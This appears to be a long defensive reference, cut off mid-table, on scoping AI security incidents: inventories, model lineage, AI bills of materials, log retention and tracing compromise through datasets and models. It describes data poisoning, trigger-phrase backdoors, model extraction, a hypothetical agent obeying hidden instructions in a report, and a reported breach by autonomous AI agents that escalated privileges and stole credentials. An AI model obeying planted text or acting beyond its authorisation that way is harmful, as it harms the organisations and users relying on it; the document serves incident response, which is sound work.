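# Finding which models, data and systems an AI security incident has affected

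## What it means to scope an AI security incident

When an attacker breaks into an organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI), security staff have to scope the incident, which means establishing which assets it touched, in what way and during what period. An AI asset is anything that goes into an AI system or that the system runs on. Examples include datasets, model files, training and build pipelines, serving systems, prompts, retrieval stores (collections of documents that a model searches before it answers), the memory that an AI agent keeps between tasks, credentials and connected tools.

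An early case shows how much a single credential can expose. Researchers at the firm Lasso Security searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, for exposed access tokens, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. According to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*, they found at least 1,500, and a query to Hugging Face's interface returned the owner and permissions of each valid one. Some tokens allowed writing as well as reading. SecurityWeek reported that this opened the repositories to theft of private models and to poisoning of training data, in which an attacker plants examples that change what a model learns. During the investigation, Hugging Face withdrew one type of token, after which its holders could essentially no longer write but could still read.

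Lasso found these tokens through research, not by investigating an attack. If a thief had found one first, the owner could have revoked it in a minute, but would then have had to work out which datasets it could write to and since when, whether anyone had changed a record, which models had trained on the changed version, and which of those models were now answering customers. Correcting the dataset would not fix the models already in service, because they were trained on the earlier version. Because the token also gave read access, the owner would also have had to check whether anyone had copied a private model.

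Leaks of this kind are still common. Truffle Security scanned 7.6 petabytes of public AI training data for credentials and found 318 live tokens that could publish software images to Docker Hub, a widely used store of packaged software. Another live token belonged to the founder of a registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

### Where scoping falls in incident response

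*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning, model theft and supply-chain compromise, from harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. The term "AI incident" can cover both, but scoping here concerns the attacks.

Most guidance on such attacks builds on a general document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work into six functions. Govern sets policy and responsibilities, Identify establishes what risks the organisation runs, and Protect puts safeguards in place. These three are continuous and prepare for incidents. Detect finds and analyses possible attacks, Respond acts on them, and Recover restores what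 they damaged. The previous edition, from 2012, showed response as a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were then relatively rare and narrow, and that a team usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Responders estimate the extent of an incident more than once. Under Detect, they make a first estimate of impact and scope, then review and refine it. Under Respond, they reconstruct the order of events and the assets involved in each. They also validate the estimate by looking for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a file name or network address that suggest an attack reached a system. Nelson and colleagues recommend that this search cover other potential targets as well as assets already known to be under attack. They say this is often one of the most challenging parts of the work, and warn that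 a superficial search may let an incident "continue indefinitely on other targets".

Several later tasks depend on the incident's scope. A team cannot remove every foothold until it has identified all the affected hosts and services, and it cannot notify affected customers or partners until it knows who they are. During recovery, it must decide whether to restore only the affected files or everything. It must also check backups before using them. Their dates matter because a backup made during the exposure window, the period when the attacker or altered material could have reached an asset, may contain the change the team wants to undo.

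Containment, which means stopping an incident from spreading, depends only partly on knowing the incident's scope. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* puts containment before investigation and sets a target of at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, whether or not anyone knows the root cause. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide summary of a 2024 guide from the investment organisation In-Q-Tel, similarly argues that every system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment because finding the cause can take weeks. These first measures are necessarily broad, because responders cannot withdraw a single model version or data source until they know which one is affected. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that an organisation unable to grasp the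 scope of impact may end up suspending the whole system.

Haste can also destroy evidence, because resetting an agent's memory or purging a conversation history contains some attacks but erases the record of them. In its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, therefore recommends making forensic copies before containment. These include copies of model weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.

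### What "affected" means for each kind of asset

An AI security incident can affect more than the model and its data. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, including labelling pipelines, preprocessing code, cloud providers and update channels. An attacker can alter, read, copy or misuse an asset, and the consequences vary considerably between classes of asset.

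| Asset | Altered | Read or copied | Misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Planted or relabelled examples change what later models learn | Private records leave the organisation | A dataset file carries an attack into the system that processes it |
| Model files | New weights, or hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off | A rival or criminal holds the model | The model works for the attacker |
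| Training and build pipelines | Every model made afterwards is in doubt | Code, settings and stored passwords leak | The attacker runs jobs on the organisation's processors |
| Serving systems | A different model or a weaker filter goes live | Users' questions and answers leak | Queries drain capacity or draw out private training data |
| Prompts, retrieval stores and agent memory | Planted text steers later answers and actions | Confidential instructions or documents leak | Searches return documents that the user has no right to see |
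| Credentials | Permissions widen, or new keys appear | A stolen key opens other systems | The thief acts as the owner |
| Connected tools | A changed tool returns false results | Data within the tool's reach leaks | The tool sends messages, spends money or ships goods |

Reading a file usually amounts to copying it, but someone can query a model without copying it. They may still recover private training data from its answers, or collect enough answers to build an imitation. CoSAI lists both as model incidents and calls them inversion and extraction. The model file stays on the server in both cases, so a responder who checks only the file-access logs will find nothing wrong.

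The response also depends on the kind of effect. If a dataset was copied, responders have to consider privacy and notification, but if it was altered, every model trained on it after the change is suspect, even if no outsider saw a record.

### Affected, exposed, unknown, cleared

This reference uses four non-standard terms for an asset's status at a given point in an investigation. An asset is **affected** if evidence shows that someone altered, read, copied or misused it. It is **exposed** if the attacker or altered material could reach it during the exposure window but investigators have not yet found any effect. It is **unknown** if its records are too incomplete to show whether it was within reach. It is **cleared** only if positive evidence rules it out. A search that finds nothing does not clear an asset, because investigators may have looked in the wrong place or the logs may never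 have existed.

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, which the company attributed to an autonomous AI agent system, shows why the last distinction matters. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that over one weekend the agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited weaknesses in the pipeline that processed it, raised their own privileges and stole cloud and other internal credentials. Quartz (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, so those assets are affected. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Based on that statement alone, they are exposed or unknown, depending on whether the attacker could have reached them. They can be cleared only after someone compares the files with a trustworthy record of what they should contain.

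The reports differ on whether the company's software supply chain had been cleared. Quartz described it as "verified clean". Axios reported only that the company had seen no evidence of tampering there, and ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) added that this rested on initial findings. The company may have completed a check between reports, or journalists may have paraphrased a single statement differently. A customer deciding whether to keep using a downloaded package would want to know which explanation is correct.

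Each status also has to specify the kind of effect. For example, an internal dataset can be affected because the attacker copied it, but cleared of alteration because its contents still match an earlier fingerprint.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary IT

After a conventional intrusion, a team can often repair a machine by rebuilding it from a clean copy. Deleting a poisoned dataset does not repair a model already trained on it, because the data has already shaped the model's weights. Thapa and colleagues count latent compromise and persistent backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger) among the consequences of attacks through data and models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can lead to malicious activity, including remote execution of an attacker's code. A deleted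 dataset may therefore still belong on the list of affected assets, and so may user conversations. CoSAI points out that user inputs may later become training data, and wants organisations to track which inputs went into which datasets.

Developers also fine-tune models (train them further on new data), merge them, compress them and use their outputs to train others, and each of these descendant models may inherit the fault. Thapa and colleagues warn of common-mode exposure, where organisations with no other connection share a weakness because they rely on the same component. A flaw in an ordinary software library spreads in much the same way, but an engineer can compare the library's source code line by line with a clean version. It is harder to find a backdoor by inspecting a model's weights.

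Testing an AI model provides weaker evidence than testing conventional software, because a model does not generally produce the same output each time it receives the same input. An investigator who replays a suspicious prompt may therefore not see what the user saw. CoSAI recommends preserving the raw outputs for this reason, and Microsoft cautions that a single test pass cannot verify a fix. A single pass also cannot show that a model is unaffected.

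Text that an AI system reads can also cause harm, without any intrusion. The AI Safety Institute gives a hypothetical example in which a company's planning agent reads an external report containing hidden instructions and orders a shipment that nobody authorised. The model's developer says the model is normal, the service provider says the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls. No one stole a password or installed malicious software, so a search for the usual traces would find nothing. The affected assets are whatever the agent acted on after reading the report, and a record of its actions exists only if somebody arranged to keep one.

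Investigators often lack the records they need to tell whether an asset was affected. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged, and architecturally complex" in an abstract for a NIST (2026) workshop. The Hugging Face attacker worked from a cluster of short-lived sandboxes, according to Quartz. Microsoft adds that privacy settings reduce the evidence further by limiting what a system records about its users. All of this makes it more likely that an asset's status will remain unknown.

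AI incidents do not need an entirely separate discipline. Raunak and Cihon leave open whether they differ from other incidents at all, and much of the Hugging Face intrusion was conventional: code-execution flaws, stolen credentials, and movement from one cluster to another. Established methods can trace those steps, but they help less with tracing what the compromised machines later produced, which may include models now running elsewhere.

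### How much method the published guidance contains

The main guidance documents all treat scope as important, but none of the material discussed here sets out a full procedure for establishing it. This is partly due to how the documents divide the work. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left detailed procedures out of Revision 3, reasoning that they change too often and vary too much for one static publication. CoSAI covers only what is specific to AI and refers readers to NIST for the rest. As a result, neither provides a procedure for following a compromise from an ordinary server into a dataset, and from there into a model.

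CoSAI's framework nevertheless offers the most usable material on scoping. Its triage table includes "Determine affected components" and "Estimate compromise scope", along with identifying affected users and data. Elsewhere it lists the evidence to collect, such as interaction logs, model versions and database queries, and recommends session identifiers that let an investigator connect events across services. It does not set an order of work or a rule for when to stop. In its sample playbook for training-data poisoning, responders scan the dataset for anomalies, then a person reviews the scores and confirms that poisoning is likely. The playbook ends there, which is reasonable for one meant only for detection, but it leaves a responder with a suspect dataset and no list of the models trained on it. The playbook for prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) has a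 similar gap. One branch filters or re-ranks the malicious document, but no step looks for other sessions that had already retrieved it.

In Microsoft's guidance, responders block known-bad inputs in the first hour, broaden the measures to related variants within a day, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. The second stage widens the search to similar attacks, but not to other assets that the first attack reached, and the guidance contains no step for listing affected assets. Microsoft also acknowledges that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

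The AI Safety Institute comes closest to describing the problem. It argues that responders struggle to choose a unit to contain, and may over- or underestimate the scope of impact, because models, data and outside services are so tightly connected. It proposes tracing dependencies across all these components with the help of a machine-readable list of what each AI system contains. However, the institute presents this as a conceptual framework and leaves implementation guides and procedures to later publications. It also attributes the four-phase cycle to Revision 3, but Nelson and colleagues present that cycle there as the previous model.

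Brennen lists nine topics for an AI incident response policy, including triage, procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents, and chain of custody (a record of who has held a piece of evidence) for affected systems and data. A team can keep that record only after someone has identified the affected systems, and the summary does not explain how to do so. This may be because it focuses on malfunctions, where the team usually knows which system malfunctioned. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker.

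The people responsible for this guidance consider it unfinished. NIST's May 2026 workshop was meant to identify gaps in current guidance, and Raunak and Cihon announced a plan there to update incident response practices for attacks on AI. The CrowdStrike framework that Perry outlined at the same event was still a draft. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked areas for investment. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten areas judged most important.

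## Records that must exist before an incident

An investigation usually begins with one compromised item, such as a stolen token or an altered dataset, and responders trace what else was affected from there. At each step they need to know what is running and where, what went into it, who owns it and what it can access. Interviews and configuration screens show the current state, but the attack may have happened months earlier, and the intruder may have changed the settings since. The organisation therefore has to keep dated records of these facts before an incident.

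### Four questions and the records that answer them

An asset inventory records each asset's owner and location. CoSAI asks organisations to keep a complete inventory of production models, with the owner, data, risks and criticality of each. It also asks them to list datasets, prompts and dependencies. Each entry also needs an identifier that appears in the logs. A name such as "support assistant" is a poor identifier because it stays the same when somebody replaces the model behind it.

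To establish what was running on a given date, responders need the history of deployments as well as the current list. This history can come from a model registry, a catalogue that numbers each version of a model, points to its files and records who put it into service and when. Serving logs connect each version to its users. The log fields that CoSAI considers essential include the time, the identity of the user or machine, the model's name and version, the documents it retrieved and the tools it called. CoSAI includes the version mainly to reveal unauthorised swaps, but responders can also use it to find every answer that a compromised version gave.

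To find out what went into a model, an investigator needs dataset versions and training-run records. Dataset versioning keeps each state of a dataset under its own identifier, so an investigator can retrieve the copy that a training run used and compare it with earlier and later copies. If a team instead keeps overwriting a folder called "latest", the earlier copies are lost. A training-run record links the data to the resulting model. It should list the dataset versions, the parent model, the code version, the settings, the account that started the run, and the digest of the finished model file (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes). Experiment trackers such as MLflow can record much of this automatically once a developer has added them to the training script.

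Run records must be searchable by input, because a responder with a poisoned dataset has to find every model that used it. Engineers mostly read the records in the other direction, from a model back to its inputs. Together, these records form an asset's lineage, the record of what it was made from and what was later made from it.

The organisation also needs to record what each asset can reach, which depends on credentials and permissions. For each service or agent, it needs to know which keys it holds, which data stores and tools those keys open, and when that last changed. This is often the weakest record. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) notes that machine and agent identities often carry elevated privileges and are difficult to inventory. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard record of the authority a deployed agent has on paper, since existing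 component lists describe an agent's software but not what it is allowed to do. Such a record shows the most the agent could have touched, but only the agent's activity logs, which a later section covers, show what it did.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent list for ordinary programs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on voluntary minimum contents in seven categories: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

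Several of these elements are directly useful for scoping. The guidance lists an identifier, version and digest for each model, a digest and provenance for each dataset, and a description of how data flows between components, including calls to outside services. It covers lineage less carefully, placing it in the model's description with intended use and limitations, although a separate element can record that one component derives largely from another. The group considered a field for how autonomously a system acts, which it thought could help in judging the impact of a compromise, but decided against making it a separate element.

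The two main formats for AI bills of materials are CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX treats a model as a component with a model card attached. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal to check AI bills of materials automatically, maps each training dataset to a separate CycloneDX component of type "data". SPDX 3 uses the class `AIPackage` for models and `DatasetPackage` for datasets, and records lineage as relationships between them. The entry below, for an invented fine-tuned model, shows where the same facts go in each format.

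| Fact | Example value | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3 field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of asset | Model | `type`: machine-learning-model | `AIPackage` |
| Name and version | ticket-router 2.3 | `name`, `version` | `name`, `packageVersion` |
| Digest of the weights file | SHA-256, 9f2c…e1 | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Supplier | Support platform team | `supplier` | `suppliedBy` |
| Parent model | open-base-7b, digest 41aa…07 | `pedigree.ancestors` | relationship `descendantOf` |
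| Fine-tuning data | tickets-2026-08, digest c03d…5b | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | relationship `trainedOn` |
| Training settings | 3 epochs, learning rate 0.00002 | `modelCard.properties` | `hyperparameter` |
| Training-run record | run 4417 | `externalReferences` | `externalRef` |

If someone discovers that the August tickets contained planted examples, a search for the digest c03d…5b will find this model. Searching only for the dataset's name might miss it, because a colleague could have copied the dataset under another name. The entry does not show where version 2.3 is running or which credentials the service holds, so the inventory is still necessary.

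### Tying a running model to its files and its training run

These records are useful only if a responder can show that they describe the model now in service. Suppose ticket-router has begun misdirecting complaints. The responder first computes the digests of the files the server has loaded and compares them with the list the team signed at release. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a specification for such lists, under which the publisher signs the digests of the individual files in a model's directory (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, 2026). Publishers usually sign with Sigstore, an open-source system. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore as computing a digest of the content, signing it, and relying on a transparency log that others can consult. If the signature is valid and the digests match, the server is running the files the signer released.

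The responder then looks for a build record whose output has the same digest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a signed build record called provenance. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it contains the identity of the build service, the instructions and parameters the service followed, the environment variables, and the digests of everything the build depended on. For a training run, a team can enter the dataset versions and the parent model as dependencies. The responder can now trace a running server to a set of files, the files to a run, and the run to its data.

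Each of these links has limits as proof. A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but attackers have published malicious releases with valid signatures. Relying on a training run's provenance record means trusting the service that wrote it. Another party can check a software build by repeating it, but few organisations could afford to retrain a large model to check a record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that current methods cannot efficiently bind signed statements about training data to the models derived from that data.

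The chain often breaks at the server. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model remains a manual step. A team can reduce the gap with little effort by having the server log each file's digest at load time. The signature may also cover too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files that accompany a model. Publishers often edit these files after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs stops that attack, though few publishers on open hubs do so.

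A model's signature does not cover converted copies either, because conversion changes the file's digest. Many people run quantized models, which are copies compressed by storing the weights at lower precision. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for such copies. An outsider could not recreate the published file exactly from the recorded inputs in any of them, because none recorded the build environment (the compiler, processor architecture and floating-point settings).

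For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part of the network. They then reproduced seven of the eight compressed model files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. An organisation that compresses its own models can easily record these details, along with digests of the input and output files. Without this record, if a rebuilt file doesn't match the original during an incident, the cause could be either tampering or a different compiler.

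### How complete the records are in practice

Most of the evidence comes from public model hubs, because researchers can inspect them in bulk. The results probably do not apply directly to a company's internal registry, but they matter to any organisation that builds on downloaded models.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 29.6% declared a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. This roughly agrees with an earlier measurement by Horwitz and colleagues, cited in *modelDNA* (2026), that more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parent. *modelDNA* adds that the field is optional and unverified, so a declared parent may also be wrong.

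Widely used models have better records, though still not good ones. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using an OWASP tool that also scores completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.70. Every file had the required structural fields, but only 39.35% named a dataset and 25.40% gave any training settings. Nearly all the files (99.99%) had a description, but only 0.22% had a meaningful one.

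Some of these gaps may come from the tool that generated the files. Several fields, including information about training, were empty in all 97,940 files, which suggests that the tool does not look for this information or cannot find it. Even a file with a high score might not help a responder, because the fields whose presence Erfan and colleagues report do not include a parent model or a file digest. They also measured only whether a field was filled in, not whether its contents were correct.

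When a model's metadata doesn't name its parent model, its documentation may. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 cases with a known parent by extracting the model names from each model's documentation. The correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and in nearly all of these it was the first one mentioned. Responders can use this method as a fallback during an incident, although models with a known parent are probably better documented than most. They should search the whole repository, because *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) found that publishers and users disagree about where in it information belongs. Researchers can also infer a parent from the model's weights, which is part of tracing altered models.

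Even a full record of a model's parent would omit most of the model's lineage. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to trace everything that four unusually well-documented model releases depended on, including models that had generated, filtered or rewritten their training data. A second model checked each link against the cited evidence. Of the 1,654 verified links, only 28 involved passing one model's weights into another, while 350 involved operations on training data. The longest chain of dependencies had eight steps, and for each release, between 75% and 82% of the links led outside the organisation that made it.

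One of the four, a research model called DR Tulu, shows how such a link stays hidden. Its main paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. If someone had tampered with ScholarQA's output, a search by declared parent would have missed DR Tulu. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that even the developers didn't know about some dependencies. They first tried to draw a reference graph by hand, but after many hours on a single model it was still far from complete. Their final graph is a lower bound because it includes only dependencies that somebody had published.

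Generating records automatically helps most when the facts already exist in a structured form. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that builds SPDX files from MLflow run records and uses a language model to fill in the descriptions. In eight open-source projects, it produced 124 fields, of which evaluators rated 59% perfect and 32% good. Third-party models are harder to document automatically. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a multinational software company in which automated lookups filled 40% of the fields for these models.

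AI systems contain plenty of ordinary software, and the more mature tools for listing its components also leave gaps. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) tested five software bill of materials (SBOM) generators on six programming languages. The generators usually recognised components installed through a package manager but often missed those that a program pulls in while it is being built or run. According to *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), package-based generators also cannot extract an agent's dependencies on outside services or on skills (packaged instructions that extend what the agent can do). Responders should therefore not treat a component's absence from a generated list as evidence that the system never used it.

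### AI that nobody registered

These records cover only the AI systems that somebody has registered. Staff also use AI tools that their organisation never approved, known as shadow AI. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches covered 602 breached organisations in 16 countries. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% of these organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, compared with 20% in the previous year's study. Only 29% regularly audited for unapproved AI, and 32% had a finished policy on governing AI or detecting unapproved use.

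The two years' figures may not be directly comparable. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of incidents, whereas IBM (2025) gave the previous year's figure as one in five organisations. ComplexDiscovery also notes that each year's study uses a different, non-random sample, so the apparent doubling may partly reflect who took part. Even so, a responder at a breached organisation should expect the inventory to be incomplete.

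The previous year's study bears more directly on scoping. Qualysec reports that it found 13% of organisations had suffered an incident involving AI models or applications, and a further 8% could not tell whether their AI systems had been compromised.

ComplexDiscovery recommends looking for unregistered tools in outgoing network traffic, browser records, single sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Sign-on logs show tools that employees opened with a work account, while an expense claim may be the only trace of a tool bought on a personal card. Neither would show a model that a data scientist fine-tuned on a laptop, so internal storage is also worth searching for large model files. Any tool or model found should go into the inventory straight away, even if its owner and data are not yet known, so that responders know to ask about it.

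### Which records to keep first

Few organisations can keep all the records described so far. The ranking below is a judgement based on how much work each record takes to keep and whether a team could recreate it after an attack.

| Rank | Record | Effort | What responders lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventory with owners, locations and credentials | A few days, then regular updates | A list to search and people to call |
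| 2 | Access, deployment and serving logs, stored away from the systems they cover | Mostly settings and storage | Evidence of who read or changed what, and when |
| 3 | Digests of model files and dataset versions | One automated step at each save | A way to show that a file has not changed |
| 4 | Training-run records | A change to each training pipeline | The list of models built on bad data |
| 5 | Old dataset versions | Storage and privacy review | A view of what changed, and a clean copy for retraining |
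| 6 | Signatures and signed provenance | Key management and a well-protected build service | Assurance that the intruder did not rewrite the digests and run records |
| 7 | Complete AI bills of materials | New tools and manual checking | A common format for exchanging facts with suppliers and customers |

The inventory comes first because without it nobody knows which logs to preserve. A team could rebuild most of it from cloud bills and interviews, but doing so during an incident would take up the days when containment matters most. Logs and digests come next because they can't be replaced later. If a file's digest is first computed after an intruder may have altered the file, it can't show whether the file was changed.

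Training-run records are almost as hard to recreate, but keeping them requires changes to every pipeline, and some teams train only a few models whose history they can piece together. An organisation that retrains every week should rank these records above digests. One that only calls an outside company's model has no training runs to record, and should focus on logging which model version answered each request and what data the organisation sent.

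Signatures rank low mainly because there is an easier substitute. If a separate account writes the digests to storage that nobody can overwrite, an intruder in the training system cannot replace them unnoticed. The organisation's own responders can trust digests stored this way, although an outside customer may reasonably want a signature.

Bills of materials come last, despite the effort governments have put into them, because for an organisation's own models they largely summarise the inventory, the digests and the run records. A tool can generate them from those records later, but the Hugging Face results show how little it can produce when the records are missing. Bills of materials are more useful for bought or downloaded models, because a supplier's list may be the only lineage information a customer ever gets. It therefore makes sense to demand them from suppliers before producing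 elaborate ones internally.

### How long to keep logs

Logs need to reach back to the start of the attack. Suppose an intruder gets in on day 0, the organisation discovers the intrusion on day 75, and the logs go back 30 days. The logs then miss the first 45 days, which include the entry itself and probably the first theft of credentials, so responders cannot tell where to begin the search. Every asset the intruder could have reached during those 45 days is at least exposed, unless another record clears it.

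The loss also grows during the investigation. If automatic deletion keeps running for ten days after discovery, the unexamined period grows from 45 days to 55. The response team should therefore suspend deletion as one of its first actions after a credible alert, and someone on the team needs the authority and access to do so at night or on a weekend.

There is little evidence on how long attacks on AI assets go unnoticed. ComplexDiscovery reports that organisations in IBM's 2026 study took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure covers breaches of every kind and includes containment time, so the average delay before discovery must be shorter, but some breaches last much longer than the mean. Given these figures, keeping records for only thirty days is plainly inadequate, and a year is a more defensible starting point.

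Keeping every prompt and answer for a year would be expensive and would create a large store of personal data that an intruder could steal. CoSAI recommends setting retention goals when designing a system, and managing limited storage through rotation and other preservation methods. One practical approach is to set retention periods by record size. An organisation can usually keep records of sign-ins, file access, permission changes, deployments, model versions and session identifiers for a year or more, because they are small. It can delete the full text of prompts and answers sooner, perhaps after 90 days. Investigators could then still find out who used which model in an older session, but could no longer read the prompts and answers.

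Lineage records should be kept longer than any log, because their useful life depends on how long the models are in use rather than on how quickly the organisation detects intruders. If a team fine-tuned a model in early 2025 and customers are still using its descendants in 2027, responders who discover that the original data was poisoned will need the two-year-old run record. The organisation should keep each run record and its digests until the last descendant is out of service, and for at least the log retention period after that.

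## The search procedure, from first alert to a stable list

Published guidance lacks a full procedure for finding what an AI security incident has affected, and Gekker and colleagues call for playbooks that teams have validated in operation. The steps below combine established practice for ordinary intrusions with research on tracing cause and effect through computer systems.

1. Record the starting point: which asset is compromised, in what way, and how the team knows.
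2. Set a provisional exposure window.
3. Preserve evidence before containment changes it.
4. Follow every link outward from the starting point (built from, reads, writes, runs on, holds credentials for).
5. Give each asset a status: affected, exposed, unknown or cleared.
6. Search all systems for any newly found indicators of compromise, whether or not a known link leads there.
7. Repeat until a full round adds nothing.

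The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets out a similar loop for federal agencies in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024). Responders return to the analysis and revise the scope whenever they find new signs of compromise. That loop covers systems, devices and accounts, and the steps above extend it to datasets, models and whatever people have built from them.

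### The starting point and the exposure window

The starting point may be only the first symptom somebody noticed. An engineer might find altered records in a dataset weeks after an intruder stole the token used to alter them. Responders should therefore trace backward to the earliest compromise they can find before searching forward from it.

King, Mao and colleagues tested this order in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, using a modified version of the Slapper worm. They released it among four web servers, with background traffic that helped generate about 1.6 million logged events. After an alarm on one server, their tool traced the attack back to the server where the worm had entered, then forward to the other two. A forward search from the server with the alarm could have missed those two, because the worm had attacked them from the server it first entered.

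An incident can have several starting points with different dates, such as a stolen token and an altered file. *Beer Path Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2025) gives an algorithm that handles multiple sources with different start times in a single pass through the links, so a team can include them all in one search.

The provisional exposure window should open at the last time responders can show the asset was sound, which is usually earlier than the first sign of tampering. If a file's digest was correct on 30 April and the first suspicious change in the logs is from 4 May, the window opens on 30 April. The window for the intruder's access closes when responders confirm that the access no longer works. The window for altered material stays open until the last copy is out of use, because a team can train a model on a poisoned file long after the intruder has gone.

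### Preserving evidence before containment changes it

Some evidence disappears within seconds, so the order of copying matters. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank evidence about AI systems from the most to the least short-lived:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds a model's working state while it computes an answer
2. The context window, meaning all the text the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents
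3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. Memory on the host machine
5. Serving logs
6. Retrieval stores
7. Records of agents' actions, and agents' memory
8. Model checkpoints and weights
9. Training data, pipelines and lineage

Accelerator memory, context windows and traffic in transit usually survive only if someone set up capture beforehand, so most teams will start with host memory and logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not evaluated it across real investigations. Their ranking will not suit every incident. For example, they rank training data as the most stable evidence, but if a nightly job overwrites a dataset, the altered version could be lost overnight.

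Published advice conflicts on whether containment can wait for this copying. Microsoft puts containment before investigation. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also puts it before scoping, and advises making the measures reversible. But the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warn in a joint advisory against acting on affected systems before responders have protected the data. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), the version published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, also lists early credential resets as a mistake. An intruder who notices a reset may switch to other stolen credentials, hide their tracks or do more damage.

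That advice works better against a hidden intruder in an office network than against an attack on a training pipeline, where every new run on altered data creates another model to trace. NIST also warns that leaving an attacker in place can be dangerous, and recommends consulting the legal department first.

Responders can often stop the harm without erasing anything. They can make a storage bucket read-only, save a training job's checkpoint and pause the job, or disconnect a server from the network while leaving it switched on. They can also send users to an older model and keep the suspect one for examination. Before revoking a token, they should save its owner, permissions and creation date, because the provider may not show these details afterwards. If only a destructive measure will stop serious harm, they should take it and write down what evidence it destroyed.

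NIST asks teams to preserve the integrity and origin of what they collect, but it does not expect a formal chain of custody for every incident. For most copies, it is enough to start by recording a digest, the time and the name of the person who made the copy.

### Following links in order of time

The method for following links comes from research on ordinary computers. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, a tool that reconstructs the steps of an attack on a Linux machine. It logs events in which one object, such as a program or file, affects another, and the time of each event. The times eliminate false connections, because a program that reads a file cannot have been affected by changes made to the file after the read.

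Suppose an investigator knows that a file has the wrong contents by time 10. BackTracker reads the log backward from there. If a program wrote to the file at time 6, BackTracker adds the program to the suspected attack and then considers only events before time 6 for that program. King and colleagues later extended the tool to also work forward. The forward search includes an event only if a compromised object affected it after the compromise.

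The same method works for AI assets. Each asset is a point in a graph, and each link is an arrow in the direction a compromise could travel, labelled with when it was in use. Computer scientists call this a temporal graph. A link counts only if it was in use after its source was compromised.

| Link | Direction of travel | Time to record |
|---|---|---|
| Built from | From a dataset or parent model to the new model | When the training run last read the input |
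| Reads | From a file to the service that reads it | Each read |
| Writes | From a service to the file it changes | Each write |
| Runs on | From a machine to the service running there | The whole period on that machine |
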